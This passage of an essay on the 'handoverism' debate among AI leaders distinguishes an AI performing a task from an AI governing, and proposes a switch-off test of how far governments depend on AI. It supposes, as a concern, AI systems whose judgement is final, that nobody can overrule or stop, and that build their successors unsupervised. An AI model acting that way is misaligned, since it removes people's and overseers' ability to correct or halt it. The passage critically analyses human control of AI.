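Amodei's rivals had already spoken up for human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he wanted people to have agency over the future, and that curing cancer while people lost all control and voice would be "a terrible sales pitch". On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They would rather never build it than lose human control of the future. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce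 it. Amodei has not said where he would draw his line either. He accuses unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

All four men therefore publicly reject rule by AI, and the current disagreement is over whether their companies' plans would prevent it. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's denial consistent with his public record. But Mowshowitz thinks that no company has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent systems, and that the only real alternative to a handover is not to build them.

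Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, described the industry's mood in a Harvard lecture later published as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball 2026). The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people agree on a future run by machines because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. If people accepted a handover for that reason, they would have little choice, much like Sparrow's villagers, who could accept the drones or face the soldiers.

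Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues that nobody voted for companies to build machines that replace people, and that nobody would. Companies do not usually need a referendum to develop a product, and elected governments can regulate AI. But this defence of AI companies is weaker if AI might eventually leave voters unable to refuse it.

### Carrying out a task and governing

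Amodei is right to distinguish performing a task from governing, but whether the task is life-critical does not settle which one an AI is doing. A self-driving car makes life-and-death decisions without governing, because its passenger chooses the destination, parliament sets the speed limit, and a regulator can take every car of that model off the road. An AI system governs when the system itself sets the aims and limits and nobody else can effectively change them or stop it.

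By this test, the program that stops Denise's payment is performing a task, however serious the result is for her. It would start to govern if it also decided how much the country should spend on disabled people and no minister could overrule it. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people. These systems would be performing a task, though an enormous one, if parliament set the principles and could change them, but they would be governing if their own judgement were final, even if they had derived it from human values.

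Calling something a task does not make it legitimate. Robodebt's software only did arithmetic, and for years the government in charge of it refused to answer for it. A collection of tasks can also turn into government without any single decision to hand over power. If every department used the same model to draft policy, rank the options and report on the results, and ministers approved nearly all of it, each system would still have a minister above it, but the ministers would have no independent way to judge what they signed. The change would go faster if AI systems also built their successors without supervision, since people would then lose their say over what the next system aims at. Amodei himself has said that it may be necessary to limit such unsupervised development.

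Parliaments could check how far governments had come to depend on AI by having them switch off one system in one region for a week, to see whether officials could still pay benefits and explain the decisions. Hospitals test their backup generators in a similar way, by cutting the mains supply. If ministers did not dare to run this test, voters would already have lost the power to take the work back from AI, without anyone having asked them.
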